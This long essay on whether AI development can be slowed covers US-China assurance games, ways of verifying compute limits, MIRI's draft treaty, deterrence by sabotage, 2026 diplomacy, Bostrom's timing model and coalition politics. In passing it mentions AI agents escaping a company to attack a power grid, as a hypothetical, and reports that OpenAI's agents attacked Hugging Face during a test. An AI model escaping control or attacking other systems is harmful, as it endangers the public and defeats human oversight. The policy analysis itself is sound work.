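| Your payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
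|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 8 | 4 |

Without inspection, holding back is the better choice only if you are more than two-thirds sure that your rival will too. At exactly two-thirds, each choice is worth about 6.7 on average.

Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of discovering a secret project early enough for the other side to join the race, in which case both sides get 4. On average, holding back against a cheat is worth 4*d* instead of 0, and cheating an honest rival is worth 8 − 4*d* instead of 8. Holding back is the better choice if the probability that your rival will also hold back is more than 2(1 − *d*)/3.

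A bolder government thinks advanced AI is safer and values racing alone at 14. Without inspection, it will race no matter what its rival does. With inspection, cheating an honest rival is worth 14 − 10*d*, so holding back, which is worth 10, is better only if *d* is above 40%. The table shows how sure each government must be that its rival is honest before holding back is the better choice.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Cautious government | Bolder government |
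|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Never holds back |
| 25% | 50% | Never holds back |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 17% | 22% |
| 90% | 7% | 7% |

Good inspection can therefore make up for a great deal of distrust, and even for some disagreement about the danger. If inspection is only mediocre, it reassures a government that already wanted to hold back but doesn't restrain one that didn't.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how long the cheating takes. If inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have a 71% chance of finding one that lasts two years, but only a 26% chance if it lasts six months. In the example, the bolder government can be deterred by a 71% chance of being caught, but not by a 26% chance. So anything that speeds up AI development also makes an agreement harder to enforce.

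Inspectors may also accuse a side that is complying. If each quarterly inspection has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one within five years is 64%. An agreement that collapses at the first accusation probably won't last that long, so the parties need a way to investigate accusations before anyone starts racing again.

### What inspectors could and couldn't see

Counting chips would be a natural first step, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Governments could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre, where inspectors would check serial numbers and compare the count with the electricity the building uses. They would probably notice if a shipment of 100,000 chips went missing, but they could easily overlook chips bought before the register began, smuggled chips, or chips made in a factory that a government kept closed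 to inspectors.

A secret site can be fairly small. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, released in 2022, use about 15 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much as a large factory. At typical efficiency, they could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. Newer chips would need less space and power. Even inspectors who know where every chip is don't know what the chips are computing, and researchers can test new methods on chips their company registered for serving customers.

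Governments could also require developers to declare large training runs in advance, including the location, the number of chips and the total number of computing operations. In 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Inspectors could check declarations against power records, but this would not directly reveal undeclared runs. A fixed reporting threshold would also go out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, a developer could stay just under the threshold and train a model that would have taken eight times as much computation when the threshold was set.

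Open models also make an agreement to slow down harder to verify. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) notes that China encourages developers to release models that anyone can download and modify. A developer might declare the original training run, but nobody could track all the later changes.

Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders given an employee's access to a company, can detect things a power meter can't, such as a skipped test or an accident managers would rather not disclose. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But evaluators might never hear of a project at another site, and they can't inspect a company or military laboratory that won't admit them. The American and Chinese governments would also be reluctant to let each other's experts into their best laboratories, since the visitors could take the methods home. Evaluators chosen by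 the American company they inspect would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

Incident reporting means telling others about accidents after they happen. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Reports could also persuade a sceptical government that the danger is real. But they depend on somebody noticing the accident and admitting to it, and they would not reveal a secret project that runs without accidents.

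The fifth proposal is a conditional commitment, in which a company or government promises to stop once named rivals have verifiably stopped. This removes the risk of going first, but it doesn't detect whether rivals have stopped. Treaties often work this way, taking effect only after enough states have ratified them. But a conditional promise requires nothing until others join, so a government that never meant to stop could choose a condition it knows its rival will refuse. Companies that agree with competitors to hold back their products may also be breaking competition law unless the government approves.

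Combining these methods would help. For example, the people who install and run hidden chips may tell an inspector about them. The hardest case for every method is a small team that discovers a much more efficient way to train AI and tests it on chips it already owns.

### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the permitted maximum to train GPT-4. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a registered site. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would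 take about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so smaller owners could do little harm. People could keep using existing models.

The limit on computation isn't enough by itself, because better methods would let developers achieve more with less computation. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This ban is the most vulnerable part of the plan, because a new algorithm is only an idea until somebody uses it, and inspectors can't search for it the way they search for chips.

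MIRI answers that inspectors don't have to find every idea. Relatively few people can do this research, so governments could question them, protect whistleblowers and lower the limit as methods improve. That might well work for some years, though it would mean watching thousands of scientists who have done nothing wrong. MIRI thinks its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that progress in AI could make it inadequate and that the political will doesn't yet exist. The treaty gets harder to enforce each year that governments wait, because there are more chips and each hidden chip can do more.

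### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan that doesn't depend on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that the leading states can already deter one another, because if one makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals might start by spying, go on to hacking that quietly spoils training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this has little to gain by trying. The three also want governments to make clear how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

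Sabotage can deter a project only if rivals know when to act, and they can't easily tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. A government that attacks too early could start a war over a harmless project, and one that waits too long will fail to stop a dangerous one.

Another weakness of quiet sabotage is that its victims may mistake it for an ordinary fault. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iran replaced the machines and carried on. The attack probably delayed Iran, but it couldn't deter engineers who didn't know they were under attack. Openly bombing a data centre would be a much clearer warning, but it would risk war between nuclear powers.

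Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that nuclear deterrence has never depended on perfectly clear limits either. A government may hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that a rival could wreck, even if it isn't sure what would provoke an attack. Large data centres are also hard to hide or defend, and spies can follow a project through its staff. This argument is fairly convincing as long as AI development needs enormous buildings, but much less so if a few thousand hidden chips are enough. MIRI's treaty would have the same problem.

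The two plans also overlap, because MIRI's draft lets members take forceful action against a state that tries to build superintelligence anyway. But threats of sabotage can make inspection harder, because inspectors need to know where data centres are, and a government that expects an attack has good reason to scatter and bury them.

Deterrence also does not protect against losing control of AI if every state builds it at the same pace. Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, seems worried about this too. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

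### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have mostly agreed to talk. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

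On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng didn't appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at that month's APEC summit in Shenzhen. It isn't clear whether the exchange took place, or what the current status of the dialogue and the incident channel is.

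Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

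This is the closest the two leaders have come to a specific limit, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes it. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be hard to monitor because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer chose a target or merely approved a machine's choice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

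Trump has also changed his tone without agreeing to slow down. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has given details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails might be rules on safety testing or military use, which wouldn't require either country to develop AI more slowly.

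The dispute over chips has got worse. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but the controls give Beijing reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead. They also make chips harder to count, because an American register wouldn't cover chips made in China. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own supply.

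### The White House accord

American developers have an assurance problem among themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

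The accord could improve safety inside each company, but it does little to reassure competitors. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Each company's findings go to its own board, and rivals have no right to see them. But the signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could make their audits more comparable.

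Above all, the accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, so a company could comply fully while moving as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Which of the four requirements the rivals have met

The United States and China have partly met the first requirement, a shared view of the danger, and none of the others. Leaders in both countries now say that people must keep control of AI, but they don't agree that the risk is large enough to justify slowing down. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by condemning "fearmongering" and "malicious competition".

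*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports more specific comments from Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold AI back over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Neither speaks for the Chinese government, but Gao's seat on the committee suggests that officials take his views seriously.

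The disagreement may be partly because Chinese developers haven't yet had the same frightening experiences as American ones. In *‘Speed up their pace’*, Stan (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, says Chinese laboratories can't yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and should speed up. If Xu is right, Chinese laboratories may come to share the Americans' worries as their own models improve. Detailed incident reports from American companies could help them do so sooner, but those companies might have to reveal embarrassing or commercially valuable information.

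The two countries have not defined a limit on AI development, although the Chinese experts are open to a narrow one. Gao thinks restrictions should apply to systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the panellists in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with self-improvement of this kind. These proposals overlap enough to be worth negotiating over. Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting and suggested that the two countries begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

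The limits that Chinese experts seem most willing to discuss are also among the hardest to check. An inspector can't tell from a chip count whether a system is rewriting its goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the forum that even a model's developers may not know in advance when it will cross a limit. A cap on computation would be much easier to verify, but it would come close to the general slowdown that Gao and Gong reject.

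The countries have no way to detect cheating either. Even if the incident channel works, each side will use it to report its own accidents, and a government that is cheating is unlikely to report itself. The countries also haven't agreed on how to respond to cheating. Each can already respond to a rival's secret project by speeding up its own work, but only if it finds out in time.

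## What follows for policy if the technology cannot be stopped?

Even if the talks between Washington and Beijing fail and no ban on advanced AI can ever hold, it could still be better for the technology to arrive later. A coastal town that is sure to face a great storm some day would want time to finish its sea wall first. Barnett and colleagues think people should hurry if AI can't be stopped, but inevitability alone is not a reason to hurry.

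Barnett and colleagues fill this gap with a separate premise, that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could dramatically lengthen billions of lives, and they think this outweighs the value of keeping human labour relevant for longer. Their argument for hurrying depends almost entirely on this premise. If every year without advanced AI is a great loss, people have a reason to hurry whether or not anyone could stop it. The claim of inevitability adds only that the technology will arrive eventually.

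It also removes one of the better objections to delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, because people might think "not today" each time it was due to end, and the world would then lose the benefits of superintelligence for good. But if barriers can only delay a technology, as Barnett and colleagues say, a pause would postpone those benefits only for as long as it lasted, so an advocate of speed can't rely on both arguments.

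### The price of a year

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived, 60 million more people would die because of a year's delay, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion, so lowering its probability by 0.7 percentage points would save about 60 million lives on average. If we count only people now alive, a year's delay would therefore have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 points, for example from 10% to 9.3%, to save as many lives as it loses. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would have to cut it by about 0.08 points.

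The example is meant as an upper bound on the lives lost by waiting. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the break-even figure falls to 0.07 percentage points. A slow rollout wouldn't lower the figure much, because every later cure would also come a year late.

The example leaves out that AI might make people's lives much better as well as longer, and that a pandemic or a nuclear war might happen during the wait. Both could make delay more harmful than the deaths alone suggest. It also leaves out disasters short of extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship, which AI could cause and extra time might help to prevent. Future generations make the largest difference. If a hundred people would live later for each person alive today, and extinction would prevent all of those lives, the break-even figure falls to about 0.007 points. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, when future lives are counted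 this way, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk.

The calculation also gives only the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay, which is 0.7 percentage points. No delay could achieve that for someone who puts the total risk at 0.1%. If someone puts it at 10%, the year would need to remove only about a fourteenth of the risk, but a delay that let a more careless developer take the lead might remove none of it or even add to it.

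### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a more detailed case for speed, also counting only people now alive. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with a fatal illness who is considering a dangerous operation.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone at once, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. This result depends on the model's assumption that the only alternative is never to launch it.

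When people can wait instead, the answer depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom derives the best waiting time, *t*, in years:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Roughly, it is worth waiting another year as long as the extra safety work lowers your chance of dying in the launch by more than your chance of dying during that year. The table shows the formula's results if the risk falls each year by a fixed fraction of its current level.

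| Risk at the start | Falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if the work hardly helps, and a long wait is unnecessary if the work goes so fast that most of it is soon finished.

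These waits are too short because the model simplifies when people die. Its death rate of 1 in 40 means about 205 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the real number. It spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive will die decades from now. With realistic death rates for people alive today, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year rises from eight months to about ten years. Bostrom uses the same rate as the starting point for his later models, so the case for short delays in those models probably depends on it too.

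In those later models, caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting longer, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence favours waiting less. Bostrom also points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Giving their interests extra weight would therefore favour an earlier launch.

His most useful suggestion is to move quickly towards a system capable of general AI, then be ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have such a system, because researchers can then test it directly.

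But a race is likely to be closest at that point. Bostrom admits that a developer with a lead of a few months has little room to pause alone. The plan also assumes that a system is fairly safe until its developer deploys it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. This criticism is a bit unfair because the paper recommends a pause, but it does fit the paper's advice to hurry until then. Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He also appears to have written, in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view.

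### What remains worth doing

Even people who are sure that advanced AI is coming usually think that something about it is still undecided. The table shows which kinds of work could still make a difference, depending on how much is inevitable.

| What is inevitable | Prevention | Delay | Choice of form | Order of development | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though advanced AI is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
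| Someone builds it unless others prevent it | Yes, if a ban binds every capable actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone builds it eventually, despite any ban | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The date is fixed too | No | No | Yes | Yes, by speeding up defences | Yes |
| The date, form and order are all fixed | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The social effects are fixed as well | No | No | No | No | No |

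Only the last row describes fatalism. Barnett and colleagues' view doesn't fit neatly into any row, because they treat the order and manner of development as roughly fixed but not the date.

Choosing the form means, for example, building several narrow systems instead of one general system, or limiting how long an AI agent can act without supervision. Changing the order means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which Bostrom has called differential technological development. Suppose AI that can design deadly viruses will arrive in 2030, and factories that can make a new vaccine within weeks will arrive in 2033. The world would be badly exposed for three years. Building the factories two years sooner would cut that to one year, even if the AI still arrived in 2030.

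It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, partly so that AI would do what people wanted. The same method helped make ChatGPT popular, and ChatGPT's success sped up the AI race.

Governments have to act even though nobody knows which row is correct. A government that is 90% sure no ban can last might still try one, since even a ban that fails after ten years would have delayed the technology by ten years. Adaptation is the safest choice because it helps in every row but the last. This is a good reason to start adapting early, but it doesn't justify relying on adaptation alone.

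### How expecting a race can start one

Whether anyone can stop AI depends partly on whether people think it can be stopped. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled a similar effect in crowds. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

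If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with someone whose threshold is 2, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as peaceful people with one troublemaker.

Granovetter's rioters respond to what they see, but AI developers often have to respond to what they expect, because data centres and research take years. Suppose everyone in the second crowd wrongly expects two people to riot. The person with threshold 0 joins, and so do the two with threshold 2. That makes three rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 3 to join, and the riot again spreads to all 100. The mistaken belief has caused a riot fifty times as large as the one people expected.

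In an assurance game, two governments would each prefer to hold back if the other did, but they can still end up racing because each expects the other to race. So we can't infer from a race that all the racers wanted one. Expectations can also make a pause more likely, if developers come to expect one and stop investing in plans that depend on speed.

Beliefs about whether advanced AI is inevitable don't affect a developer that would build it whatever others did, and they can't make an impossible machine work. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and nobody has measured how much each one's decision depends on what the others do, so one company's change of mind might stop the race or make no difference.

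### Learning to like what seems certain

Psychologists have tested whether people come to approve of outcomes they expect. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five forecasts, which ranged from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. The forecasts were supposedly made by experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1%. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a nine-point scale.

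Democrats and Republicans tended to rate a candidate higher when the forecast favoured him, even if he belonged to the other party. The effect was only modest when Democrats rated Bush. People who supported neither party showed no such effect, presumably because they cared less about the result.

In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rising or falling, by either a large or a small amount. Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it was, even if it was a rise, but likelihood made no clear difference for small changes. They still preferred cuts to rises, so expecting a large rise made them dislike it less but didn't make them want it.

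Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012, *Reactance Versus Rationalization*) found that people can come to favor a restriction that is certain but resist one that is only likely. They told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and another read that it would lower them if officials voted to, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a decision, the first group liked the lower limits more. The second group liked them less, but that result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Both effects came mainly from people who often drove.

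Researchers repeated the test with 258 Americans, using a ban on phone use while driving. People who thought the ban was certain cared less about being able to use their phones, while those who thought it had even a small chance of failing cared more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was going to apply in India.

If these results carry over to AI, telling people that it is certain to transform their lives would make them accept it, while telling them that it is very likely but still avoidable would make them resist. It is far from certain that they do carry over. The groups were small, averaging about 17 students for each version of the tuition question and 32 people for each version of the phone question. The studies measured what people wrote on a questionnaire, not whether they voted or protested. The two papers also differ about outcomes that are likely but uncertain, perhaps because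 a tuition rise doesn't forbid anyone to do anything. Laurin and colleagues say that people might not accept a change that is too sudden or abhorrent, and the loss of everyone's job to machines could well be both.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either paper. The closest follow-up is Laurin's own *Inaugurating Rationalization*, which reports three field studies, one of them preregistered (she recorded her plan in advance). In one study, San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it had taken effect. These results support the general idea but also suggest that much of the acceptance comes after a change rather than before it.

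### What Americans expect

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Yet 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). He is right that he can't control AI alone, and the same is true of almost any voter. His view would be fatalistic only if he also thought that voters and governments couldn't control it together.

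Many people doubt that anyone will stay in control of AI. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. But 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% called both likely. These answers are better evidence of unease than of a settled forecast.

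Doubts about government are just as common. In a May 2026 poll, two-thirds of respondents said US policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a September poll in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and a government could do both only if China slowed down too.

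These pollsters asked people what they wanted and whom they trusted, not whether anyone could slow AI down. Still, the public seems more resigned than persuaded. If Laurin and colleagues are right, the widespread discontent might even be a sign that people don't yet regard the outcome as settled.

### Who gains from calling AI inevitable

Critics regard talk of inevitability as a sales technique. A manager who believes that every competitor will soon run on AI will buy it out of fear, even if the product isn't much good yet. In 2023 Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained that a few chief executives had decided for everyone that general AI should exist, and that the public was left to discuss how to control it while hardly anybody asked whether people wanted it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Vox she found it strange that people called for care with such AI when they could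 say that nobody needs it. Vox also reported a poll of 1,118 Americans in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

The critics are right that AI companies benefit from the claim that nobody can stop AI, though that doesn't make the claim false. The companies' motive matters more than a seller's usually would, because convincing rivals, customers and officials that AI can't be stopped makes it harder to stop. That is a good reason to ask for evidence from people who don't profit from the answer.

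People who think advanced AI is inevitable can reply that trying to stop it has downsides. Bostrom lists many ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful. If campaigners predict a catastrophe and none happens, the public may ignore the next warning. A ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects. People who spend years on a hopeless treaty could also have spent that time on vaccines, pensions or the security of power grids.

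Bostrom calls these dangers plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also says a failed campaign might do some good, because governments may fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

The case for concentrating on adaptation is weaker when adaptation takes a long time. If a country needs ten years to rebuild its tax and welfare systems, and AI will replace most of its workers in six, delaying AI by four years is part of adapting. Some adaptation policies, such as laws that make it harder to dismiss workers or data-centre taxes that fund welfare, would also probably slow AI a little, even if legislators didn't intend that. So people who have given up on stopping AI still have to decide how fast they want it to come.

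## What kind of coalition can change AI policy?

Voters who want AI to be developed more slowly or more safely can rarely change the law without allies. A researcher who studies the risk of human extinction may know what a good law would require but may not have a membership that will call senators. A teachers' union has members in every district but may know little about how AI is trained, so the two together could offer a legislator both expertise and votes.

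Allies also want things in return, so a group may have to accept a weaker law. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of passing the law it wants, which it values at 100 units. With allies, it has a 25% chance of passing a weaker law, which it values at 30. On average it gets 5 units alone and 7.5 with allies, so the alliance is worth joining. But if the alliance alarms an industry into spending heavily against the weaker law, and the chance of passing it falls to 15%, the average drops to 4.5 and the group would do better alone.

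Larger alliances also have fewer demands that every partner will accept. If each partner independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing any given demand, three partners will all accept it about half the time, but ten will do so only 11% of the time. In practice, groups with similar politics tend to refuse the same things, but this makes agreement more likely only if the partners are alike.

### Partners with other motives

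In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described how people with opposite motives can support the same law. Baptists wanted bars and liquor stores closed on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same because it removed their legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone.

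The bootleggers care about the details of a rule more than its purpose. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, for example, but never a ban on drinking it. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned fairly clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. In the 1990s, rules protecting the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to protect only 320,000 acres of its own, and its first-quarter profit rose by 81% as the price of wood went up.

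People who accuse Anthropic of supporting regulation to keep out competitors are calling it a bootlegger. Yandle would advise looking for rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing companies. By that test, a ban on new data centres is more suspicious than a limit on the size of training runs. The ban would favour companies that already own many data centres, much as the owl rules favoured Weyerhaeuser, while the limit would mainly restrict the leading AI companies. Yet the most enthusiastic supporters of data-centre bans are local residents who want nothing to do with any AI company.

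Yandle's theory is a useful warning but weak evidence about any particular law. Almost every regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone looking for a bootlegger will nearly always find one, and a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. The practical danger for the Baptists is that the bootlegger will leave the coalition as soon as the rule starts to cost it money.

### How often lobbying works

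Most lobbying to change policy fails. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues that American lobbyists worked on between 1999 and 2002. They chose the issues at random, giving more weight to those that attracted more lobbying, and interviewed over 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four. When policy did change within four years, large changes were more than twice as common as small ones. Most of the issues involved at least six years of lobbying.

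The side with more money, members or famous organisations did only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to Chicago Reference's summary of the book, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Baumgartner and colleagues think this is mainly because a strong side tends to attract strong opponents. So the weak correlation doesn't show that money is useless. If groups spend most when they face a powerful opponent, they will often lose expensive fights even if the money improves their chances.

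Allies in government, especially the president, helped more. About 40% of the people actively promoting a position were officials. One of the best predictors of success was whether a group was defending the existing policy or trying to change it.

These findings support a varied alliance more than a merely large one. Fewer than 60% of interest groups had their own lobbyist, but over 80% of the sides did, because a side usually included a member who could supply what the others lacked. Members didn't have to like one another or even coordinate. For instance, environmentalists and carmakers both supported new limits on sulphur in petrol after a scientific report found that cutting it would reduce harmful emissions more than redesigning car engines would. Oil refiners opposed the limits but had trouble answering the evidence, and the next administration, which was Republican, extended the limits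 to diesel.

AI attracts far more attention than most of the issues in the study. Among the few very prominent issues, such as normal trade relations with China, large policy changes were slightly more common than no change. These issues were too few to prove much, but a campaign on AI might reasonably hope to do better than average.

Defending existing policy is easier than changing it, and which campaigns have that advantage depends on what they want. The United States has no law limiting how capable an AI system may be, so people who want a pause have to change existing policy. But several states already regulate AI developers, so the companies that want Congress to override the states have the harder task, and everyone who likes any of the state laws can join in defending them.

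### What each group wants

The table gives a rough map of the possible partners. Each group contains people who would disagree with its row.

| Group | Mainly wants | Would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worried about extinction | A pause, or strict limits on the most capable AI | A law that covers only today's products |
| Critics of present harms | Remedies for bias, surveillance and fraud | An agenda that treats these as distractions |
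| Unions | A say in how employers use AI | Automation without bargaining |
| Artists | Consent and payment when developers use their work | A copyright exemption for AI training |
| Parents' groups | Chatbots that are safe for children | Legal immunity for chatbot companies |
| Churches | Protection for human dignity and work | A future in which most people aren't needed |
| Opponents of data centres | Local control and lower electricity bills | Fast construction, whoever the owner is |
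| National-security advocates | A lead over China and protection against theft | A slowdown that China doesn't join |
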